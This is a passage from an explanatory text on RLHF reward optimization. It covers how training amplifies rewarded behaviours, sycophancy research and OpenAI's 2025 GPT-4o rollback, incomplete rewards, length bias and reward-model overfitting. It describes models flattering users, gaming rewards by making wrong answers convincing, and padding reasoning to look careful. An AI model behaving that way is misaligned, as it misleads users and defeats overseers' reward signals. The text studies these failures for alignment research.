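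Matching the raters' proportions makes sense for matters of taste, but not when one answer is wrong. In the earlier example of drug doses, raters noticed mistakes so rarely that the answer with the right dose won only 55% of comparisons. A policy that matched them would give the wrong dose 45% of the time. Standard training at $\beta = 0.05$, starting from even odds, would give the wrong dose only 2% of the time, because strong optimization enlarges any preference in the reward, including a weak one for the truth.

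### Which behaviors grow

With more than two possible answers, a general formula predicts what training will change. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measurement of an answer, such as whether it contains an apology. Shapira and colleagues prove that its average changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

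The covariance on the right is positive when, among the starting model's answers, those with a high $g$ tend to have a high $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula follows from the closed form, which makes the new average of $g$ equal to the old average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$. In the long-and-short example at $\beta = 1$, the exponential weights are 1.5 and 1, $Z$ is 1.25 and the covariance is 0.125, so the share of long answers grows by $0.125/1.25 = 0.1$, from 50% to 60%.

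Training can make a behavior more common even if no one intended it. If the starting model's accurate answers also happen to be its longer ones, rewarding only accuracy will still make its answers longer.

When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the change is roughly the covariance of $g$ with the reward, divided by $\beta$. A behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't then becomes more common if the answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't.

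The change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behavior. If that probability is $p$, the formula contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge would hardly drift. That holds for weak optimization, but strong optimization can overcome a low starting rate. With a reward gap of 0.405 and $\beta = 0.1$, a behavior rises from 1% of answers to 37%.

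Under strong optimization, comparing average scores can even mispredict which kind of answer will become more common, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model corrects it half the time and agrees the other half. Every correction scores 1. Among the answers that agree, 99 in 100 score 0 and one scores 5, so corrections score far higher on average. At $\beta = 1$, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 48%, and a developer who tested only this setting would expect stronger optimization to reduce it too. At $\beta = 0.5$, where optimization is stronger, agreement instead rises to 97%, nearly all of it from answers that score 5.

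Developers can also optimize against a reward without further training, by drawing $N$ answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance formula for this method, called best-of-$N$, in which an answer's rank replaces the exponential of its reward, so the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. If long answers outrank short ones by any margin, a model that initially gives long answers 50% of the time returns one 94% of the time with four draws.

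### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed the formula to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to affirm a user's view even when that view conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Earlier studies had found that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. This may be because raters like answers that feel supportive.

When the Bradley-Terry model describes raters correctly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The type of answer with the higher average reward can therefore differ from the type raters choose more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where it is plainly absurd. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is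 −0.09, so correcting answers get a higher reward on average.

If the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, even the raters' average log-odds can be a misleading guide to which answers the fitted reward favors. The paper constructs four answers for which the log-odds favor agreement by 0.32 on average, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. Swapping the labels gives a case where raters favor correction on average but the reward favors agreement. The researchers also prove that the reward must favor the same side as the raters when the raters' average preference is large enough compared with the model's average error on such pairs.

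Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a test set built on collections of factual questions such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts included a hesitant wrong guess. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models, which had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

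Responses that corrected the user scored higher on average for most prompts, but responses that agreed scored higher for roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher and applied best-of-$N$ to a different model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on written answers. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. The reward could still favor correction on most prompts, because the total change depends on the size of each reward gap and how evenly the model's responses were split between agreement and correction, rather than on the number of prompts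 favoring each.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different claims, and the researchers did not control for the length or emotional tone of the responses. A reward model that gives encouraging prose higher scores would then appear to reward agreement. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. The match between the measured gap and the direction of change is stronger evidence, because the responses in that test came from another model without the special instructions.

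A similar problem appeared in a deployed product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

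A small change in how developers weight two rewards can reverse the model's behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward is 0.3 higher when the model corrects the user, and the reward from user ratings is 0.5 higher when it agrees. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the total is 0.14 higher for correcting, and a model that was equally likely to do either before training will agree 20% of the time after training at $\beta = 0.1$. With equal weights, the total is 0.10 higher for agreeing, and the model will agree 73% of the time.

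Sycophancy may also depend on who gives the ratings. A thumbs-up usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt, who may share any mistaken belief it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they did not test this.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward. If those ratings favor flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

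In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality can't capture every preference. It gave no measurements with these explanations. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part", so the case fits the theory but doesn't confirm it.

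### What happens to things the reward leaves out

Sycophancy grew because something in the reward favored it. A reward can also cause harm by ignoring something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case mathematically as a person giving a robot an incomplete goal.

In the model, the world has $L$ attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot increases its reward step by step until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum.

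If the process settles at a final state, every attribute the reward ignores ends at its minimum. As long as an ignored attribute is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward counts. That increases the reward, so the process has not settled. This holds however little the reward gains and however much the person loses, because the reward does not include that loss.

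Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They want the highest sum of these four attributes, but the squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and quality.

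Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. At first the trade raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the reward keeps rising past that point, and is highest when revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, so the designers are worse off than if they had done nothing.

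The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. An ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This typically happens when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or takes more resources to produce. If the attributes traded off at a constant rate that matched their value to the person, moving resources between them would do no harm.

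They also show when an incomplete reward is safe to optimize:

- If the robot can hold the ignored attributes fixed, a reward that values the others correctly rises and falls with the person's true utility.
- If the reward covers the attributes that matter most per unit of resources, and the robot wastes nothing, small steps improve matters. In the example, revenue and quality matter most at the start, and this stops being true when all four attributes reach 5.
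- If the person can keep changing which attributes the reward covers, and the robot moves slowly enough between changes, the improvements continue until the leading attributes matter equally.

The second and third results depend on the assumption that the robot wastes nothing. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a large amount of an attribute the reward leaves out for a tiny gain in reward, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

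The model fits RLHF only partly. It assumes that attributes compete for limited resources, as thoroughness and brevity do in a single answer. Accuracy and politeness usually don't compete, so a reward that ignores politeness need not produce rude answers. The model also assumes that optimization continues to the end, whereas the KL penalty stops a policy partway. But the penalty limits the total change in the policy and doesn't protect any particular attribute. If the reward leaves out honesty, for instance, optimization could still make explanations much less honest within the allowed divergence.

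The opposite mistake is to reward something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable final goal by way of an intermediate one. A flawed reward gives a large amount $M$ at the final goal, but the agent can also stay at the intermediate stage and collect $M/20$ per step on average. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If this lasts 100 steps, going for the final goal yields only about $M/100$ per step, so the best policy under the flawed reward is to stay at the intermediate stage forever. This failure requires many steps, so it is more relevant to AI agents than to single answers.

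### When optimizing an imperfect reward still helps

The covariance formula holds for any bounded measurement, and one possible choice is the true quality $q$ of an answer. Training then improves average quality exactly when $q$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ have a positive covariance among the starting model's answers. For weak optimization, it is enough that better answers tend to get higher rewards. If the reward is the true quality plus an error $e$, then

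$$\mathrm{Cov}(q, r) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q, e),$$

so a little training helps unless the error favors worse answers strongly enough to cancel the real differences in quality.

An error that is statistically independent of quality does little harm. In the closed form, $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for quality and one for the error, and average quality rises exactly as much as it would under a perfect reward with the same $\beta$. Suppose half of a starting model's answers are accurate and half are long, independently of each other, and the reward adds 1 for accuracy and 0.405 for length. After training at $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.9% of answers are accurate and 98% are long. If people care only about accuracy, rewarding length has done them no harm. If they also value their time, length is part of quality, so the error is no longer independent of it.

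Errors that depend on quality are more dangerous. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models learned to make wrong answers convincing, and these low-quality answers get high rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true and the learned reward the proxy gap. They write that high reward goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. This is one reason true quality can rise at first and later fall.

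Wang and colleagues also argue that a reward often gives the same score to very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and that training pushes models toward the kind that is easier to produce. In the closed-form solution, however, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. If training does shift a model toward fabricated proofs, either the reward scores them slightly higher or the optimization algorithm finds them more easily and so departs from the closed-form solution.

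The benefit of concentrating on high rewards also depends on how stable the goal is. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) finds that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches true quality. When future uses are uncertain or involve several goals, training on one fixed weighting of goals makes the model less adaptable, a loss he calls a "capability tax". A company that trains a chatbot for general customer service might accept this loss. A developer whose model will serve doctors, novelists and programmers has more reason to optimize gently, because each group may want answers that the others would rank low.

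## Why models trained for helpfulness write long answers

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it warned that the model was often too wordy. It blamed overoptimization and biased training data, in which raters had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Researchers have studied this tendency partly because length, unlike helpfulness, is easy to measure automatically. Extra length can come from the raters' values, their mistakes, the reward model, or optimization.

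### How length gets into the reward

A longer answer is often more helpful because it has room for an example, an exception, or a second method in case the first one fails. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which longer responses won comparisons mainly because they contained more information, although the judges were language models. To the extent that people value the extra content, a reward that rises with length is correct.

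Raters may also prefer answers that look thorough. Wang and colleagues argue that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of care. A rater comparing two answers about inheritance tax can quickly see which one has more headings, but needs time and expertise to judge whether the headings matter. The learned reward then includes the raters' bias, as with the confident but wrong answer discussed earlier.

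Raters also read under unusual conditions. Reading is their job, while a user usually wants to get back to something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer of $\ell$ words has the value

$$v(\ell) = 2\log \ell - c\,\ell,$$

where the first term is the benefit of more content, which grows more and more slowly, and $c$ is the cost of reading one word. The best length is $2/c$. For a user with $c = 0.02$ it is 100 words, and for a rater who feels only a quarter of that cost it is 400. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would favor 400 words, although a 400-word answer is worth about as much to this user as an eight-word one.

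The reward model can add its own error. Length is much easier for a neural network to detect than accuracy or relevance, so if longer answers win somewhat more often in the data, the network can reduce its loss by scoring length itself. Researchers use the term length bias for a reward model's tendency to reward length beyond what it adds to an answer's quality. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found that scores rose strongly with length. They warn that such a model can do almost perfectly on held-out comparisons, because length and preference are correlated there too, and still be a bad guide for training a policy.

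### One question from two readers

The problem of hidden context, such as what a reader needs the answer for, would remain even if raters made no mistakes and the reward model had not learned its shortcut. Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. One is standing over the stain and wants two lines, while the other is writing a manual for a cleaning company and wants two pages. If their prompts are identical, the reward model gives each answer the same score for both of them.

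Suppose 60% of the people who send a prompt want a long answer and the other 40% want a short one. A policy whose only input is the prompt can satisfy at most 60% of them, by always writing a long answer. If it chose at random and wrote long answers 60% of the time, it would satisfy only 52%, because $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A policy that also received each person's preference as input could satisfy everyone.

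Sometimes the prompt contains the missing information, as when a user writes "briefly" or asks in a way that shows how much they already know. A short answer with an offer of more detail would also serve both readers fairly well.

A dataset can show almost no overall preference for length even when its readers want very different amounts of text. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines a dataset of invented personas in which preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. For personas who were AI professors, however, the preferred answers were clearly longer. A language model supplied these preferences, so they illustrate the point but may show only what the model associates with professors.

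### The study that measured the drift

The most detailed account of how length grows during RLHF comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They started with versions of Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta, that had already learned to follow instructions. They then trained reward models and policies on three datasets meant to teach helpfulness:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions, labelled by people.
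- Stack has technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. The researchers used 100,000 pairs of answers and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, following instructions that made one of them less helpful, so no person chose between them.

The researchers judged the trained models with AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI's language models to imitate 12 human annotators. Each win rate below is the share of comparisons a trained model won against the model before RLHF, so 50% would mean no improvement.

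| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
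| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The first two rows show how a weak preference for longer answers became a strong one. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but length accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward model's scores for answers to the same question. Optimization could enlarge the effect further. Even if the longer answer had only the reward advantage that a 55.7% win rate implies, training to the exact optimum at the researchers' KL weight of 0.04 would multiply the odds of the model producing it rather than the shorter one by about 300.

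To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training, and 98% of the gain came from writing longer ones. The 98% figure is less certain than it looks, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the KL weight, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length rose, but only to 15%.

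On Stack, about half of the gain came from something other than length. The starting answers were already close to the maximum allowed length, so they had little room to grow. Technical answers may also have had other features that the reward model could learn.

### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|.$$

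Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5. A model trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on human preferences won 58%. With 500 test questions, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. The formula also did about as well as the learned reward on the other two datasets.

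A simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the last row of the table. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%, even though the answers grew to 167 tokens.

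The experiment is stronger evidence against the learned reward than in favor of length. The reward was learned from thousands of human comparisons, but by this test it was no more useful than a simple formula. It also made answers almost twice as long as the formula did, 230 tokens instead of 118, with little or no benefit.

Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. But a reward model trained on harmlessness scored shorter answers slightly higher, and training with it did not make answers longer. A refusal is short and usually harmless. The added length therefore seems to come from what counts as helpful in the data, not from reinforcement learning as such.

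### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to policy training: tripling the KL weight, leaving out answers above a length limit, subtracting a penalty for length, and rescaling the rewards. Whenever training worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's. The length penalty prevented the model from learning on WebGPT and Stack, and leaving out long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD.

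On WebGPT, though, answers could apparently be shortened with little loss of quality. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens, and the shorter answers still won 49% of direct comparisons with the longer ones, as scored by simulated judges. On RLCD, by contrast, every change that worked at all produced a model that won only 41% to 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

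The researchers also tried to correct the preference data. They removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The effect of this balancing varied greatly:

- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so little of what it had learned survived the removal of length.
- On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% and the correlation between reward and length practically disappeared. The policy then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard RLHF model.
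- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, although length no longer predicted the labels.

The Stack result shows that RLHF can improve answers while shortening them. To explain the more puzzling RLCD result, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned individual pairs. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together throughout training, which means the models never learned to tell the answers apart. The few confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, as did the great majority of the confident mistakes. They conclude that a few easy pairs may teach the model to rely on length even when the dataset as a whole is balanced. In RLCD, the helpful replies may also differ from the deliberately unhelpful ones in detail and enthusiasm, both of which usually make a reply longer.

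Two other changes to the data had mixed results. Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question reduced the reward models' correlation with length on all three datasets without making them less accurate. The resulting policy beat the standard model on Stack, roughly tied with it on WebGPT, and did worse on RLCD. Training only on pairs that were difficult for the reward model produced worse policies on WebGPT and Stack and made no difference on RLCD. No single change worked on all three datasets, perhaps because length is partly a sign of quality.

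These were small models from 2023, and a modern system trained on far more varied data may behave differently. The win rates also depend on simulated judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favor longer answers. The division of the reward gain avoids this problem because it uses only the reward model's scores and answer lengths.

### What human and model judges choose

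In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a smaller model had written to three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as draws. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

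That result alone doesn't prove a bias, since the longer blog posts may have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's choices with the human choices recorded in Anthropic's dataset. People tended to favor longer answers too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had picked the longer answer, but often still picked the longer one when they had picked the shorter. On Saito and colleagues' measure of this difference in agreement, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

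A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge would therefore train on a stronger preference for long answers than the raters have. The comparison uses human choices as the standard, so it can't show how much of the human preference for length is a mistake. To measure that, researchers need cases in which the extra text is known to be worthless or wrong.

Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test of model judges in which researchers padded lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded list higher more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Borisov and colleagues cite another experiment, with arithmetic questions whose answers were already stated in the text. Models trained with RLHF produced long calculations anyway, sometimes introducing errors. Although GPT-4 had rarely favored repeated list items, as a judge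 here it preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

The preference for length also depends on how answers are judged. According to Saito and colleagues, another group found that GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage when it graded each summary separately, but the effect was much weaker when it compared two summaries. RLHF nearly always uses pairs, so it may encourage length by putting a fuller answer next to a barer one.

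Some reward models that score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer also have a length bias. Wang and colleagues report work in which these models scored longer steps higher even when the logic was the same. They also describe models that learned to repeat thoughts or make pointless self-corrections because this looked like careful reasoning.

### Answer lengths in 2025 and 2026

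Whether current chatbots write too much depends on whether one counts the working that reasoning models produce before they answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, in which the average output on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold a year for reasoning models. Much of the growth in reasoning models is probably in their working, which users often don't see. This growth also has a different cause, since developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, where longer working can help a model get the answer right.

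The trend is much weaker in the answers that users see. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Some are simple factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*. Others ask for a single line of code, and the rest are vague or nearly empty messages that are best answered with a brief request for clarification. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many extra characters each model produced, excluding any separate reasoning.

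Newer models were slightly wordier on average. The correlation between release date and extra length was only 0.21 across 57 models, which means that release date accounted for about 4% of the variation. The least wordy model of all was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with about 23 extra characters. The first ChatGPT, which OpenAI had called excessively verbose, also came from the GPT-3.5 series, although Borisov and colleagues may have tested a different version. Several developers have since reversed the drift:

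| Models, from older to newer | Extra characters |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7 | 1,427 → 931 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 540 → 226 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 51 → 167 → 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200 → 285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 313 → 343 |

Answers became much shorter in Google's Gemini Pro line and the Chinese GLM series, but longer in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 wrote only 97 extra characters, and the change for Llama is within the margin of error. More capable models are therefore not necessarily wordier, and Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences to choices made in training after the model has learned to predict text.

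Answers can get shorter on average while getting longer for some kinds of prompts. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the typical excess fell from 396 characters to 21 on requests for one line of code, stayed at about 50 on factual questions, and rose from 58 to 190 on vague messages. Vague messages reveal the least about what the user wants, and many models respond to them by guessing. When the researchers sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash replied with a list that included molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

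Such prompts can't show whether answers to harder questions are too long. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared models' answers with the reference answers in several datasets. Answers from the GPT-3 family were mostly one to three times as long as the reference, those from GPT-4 and several other models three to ten times, and those from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 often more than ten times. These ratios depend partly on how brief the references were, and most of the models are now old.

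*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares models with experts on difficult legal questions. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words and GPT-5.5 about 990, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote only about 350. Models that wrote more were generally more accurate, but the paper attributes this to their ability rather than to length, because GPT-5.5 was the second most accurate and among the briefest. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed legal points. A law student might welcome this material, but a law firm partner who wants the holding and the authorities would have to search for them.

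Long replies may also lower a model's performance over the course of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated many conversations about the same tasks. On five of six tasks, performance was 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. The long replies may have caused the failures, for example by introducing wrong assumptions that the model later relied on. But a model may also write more because it has already misunderstood the task. Borisov and colleagues cite a study that supports this second explanation, having found that longer answers were associated with greater uncertainty and lower accuracy.

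Borisov and colleagues cite research on explanations of search results, which found that people want simple explanations for simple matters and longer ones only when the subject requires them. They also cite a study that linked lower mental effort in chatbot conversations to a greater willingness to keep using the chatbot. These findings suggest that people prefer answers whose length fits the question, rather than short answers in general, but neither study was designed to measure how long people want a current chatbot's answers to be.

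Developers have begun to treat wordiness as a fault to correct. Some models have settings for how much they write, which let a user or programmer supply some of the information missing from a prompt. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised "clearer, more concise answers" from ChatGPT's new default model. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes OpenAI as also wanting to reduce "the verbosity and overformatting that can make responses too long". A later release note, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, again promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

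It is unclear how much shorter GPT-5.5 Instant's answers became. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reported that the model uses about 30.2% fewer words, as though this were a general average. But the figure seems to describe a single example, because the passage quoted in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model* then praises the tone of "its response". Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* describes a reporter's informal trial that found tighter answers, and gives the reduction as roughly 30% "in certain scenarios".

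If a new model gives shorter answers, we can't tell from that alone what its developer changed. The developer may have given raters different instructions, made the reward model less sensitive to length, or added a length penalty that cancels a bias toward long answers still present in the reward. Shortening every answer also helps someone who needs a quick answer about a carpet at the expense of someone writing a manual. OpenAI promised both more concise answers and better use of what users have already shared, including past chats, which could help the model tell such readers apart.

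## How misspecification differs from overfitting

A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers can buy more comparisons or change what the reward model learns from. Which of these helps depends on where the error comes from. Write $r^*$ for the true value of an answer, $\hat r$ for the learned reward, and $r^\circ$ for the reward that the same fitting method would settle on with unlimited comparisons from the same source. Then

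$$r^* - \hat r \;=\; \underbrace{(r^* - r^\circ)}_{\text{misspecification}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r^\circ - \hat r)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Only the estimation error, which includes overfitting, shrinks as data of the same kind accumulate.

The rater in the earlier example picks a wrong answer over a correct one 73% of the time because the wrong answer sounds confident. The true reward of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one is −1. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted gap is +1, so misspecification contributes −2 to the error, measured as the true gap minus the learned gap. If the developer has only 20 comparisons and the wrong answer wins 12 of them instead of the expected 14 or 15, the learned gap is $\log(12/8)$, or 0.41. The estimation error is then +0.59, which partly cancels the misspecification error and leaves a total error of −1.41. If the developer collects 2,000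 comparisons, the learned gap will probably be within 0.1 of 1, which is further from the truth than the gap learned from 20.

When many people use a system, "true value" needs a definition. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) defines it as the average of the rewards that different users would assign. A flexible reward model could represent that average, since it is a single number for each answer. But a reward fitted to anonymous comparisons can differ from the average, as the college chatbot example showed.

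The best fit $r^\circ$ also depends on which answers people compare. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that no function the reward model can represent exactly matches the true human reward. Developers usually collect comparisons of the starting model's answers. Training then changes the policy, and a different one of these functions would best approximate the true reward on the new answers. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

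Sometimes even unlimited comparisons leave the best fit undetermined. Liu and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, so the comparisons determine only the weights that affect those differences. Suppose that in every pair the answer with one more fact is also 20 words longer. A reward of 1 per fact and a reward of 0.05 per word then predict every choice equally well. Their scores diverge only when the policy starts writing longer answers without extra facts. Relying on the word count is shortcut learning, a form of the misgeneralization described earlier.

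Any of these errors can cause overoptimization, because policy training reinforces whatever scores well. A developer who sees true quality fall while the learned reward keeps rising can't tell from that alone which kind of error is responsible.

### Overfitting when the reward has the right form

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that a learned reward can be badly wrong even when its form is correct. In its example, option A is worth 1, B and C are worth 0, and people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. The fit keeps improving as the learned gap between A and C widens in favor of whichever option won that single comparison, so the gap grows without limit. C has a 27% chance of winning, and if it does, a policy heavily optimized for the learned reward will always choose C, even though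 A is worth more.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the error vanishes with unlimited data when each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. If people had compared A with C ten times, C would have won all ten in only about two of every million such datasets. But a large dataset overall doesn't ensure a small error. For any number of comparisons above 500, they construct a case in which the rare pair appears about once on average and the fit is still arbitrarily wrong with a probability of at least 9%. Real preference data include many kinds of answer that are rarely compared.

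The researchers also looked for overfitting in language models. They replaced the human labels on comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with choices simulated from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With the standard method, the loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. For policy training, they used the version of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss, but the policy still overoptimized within a few thousand steps.

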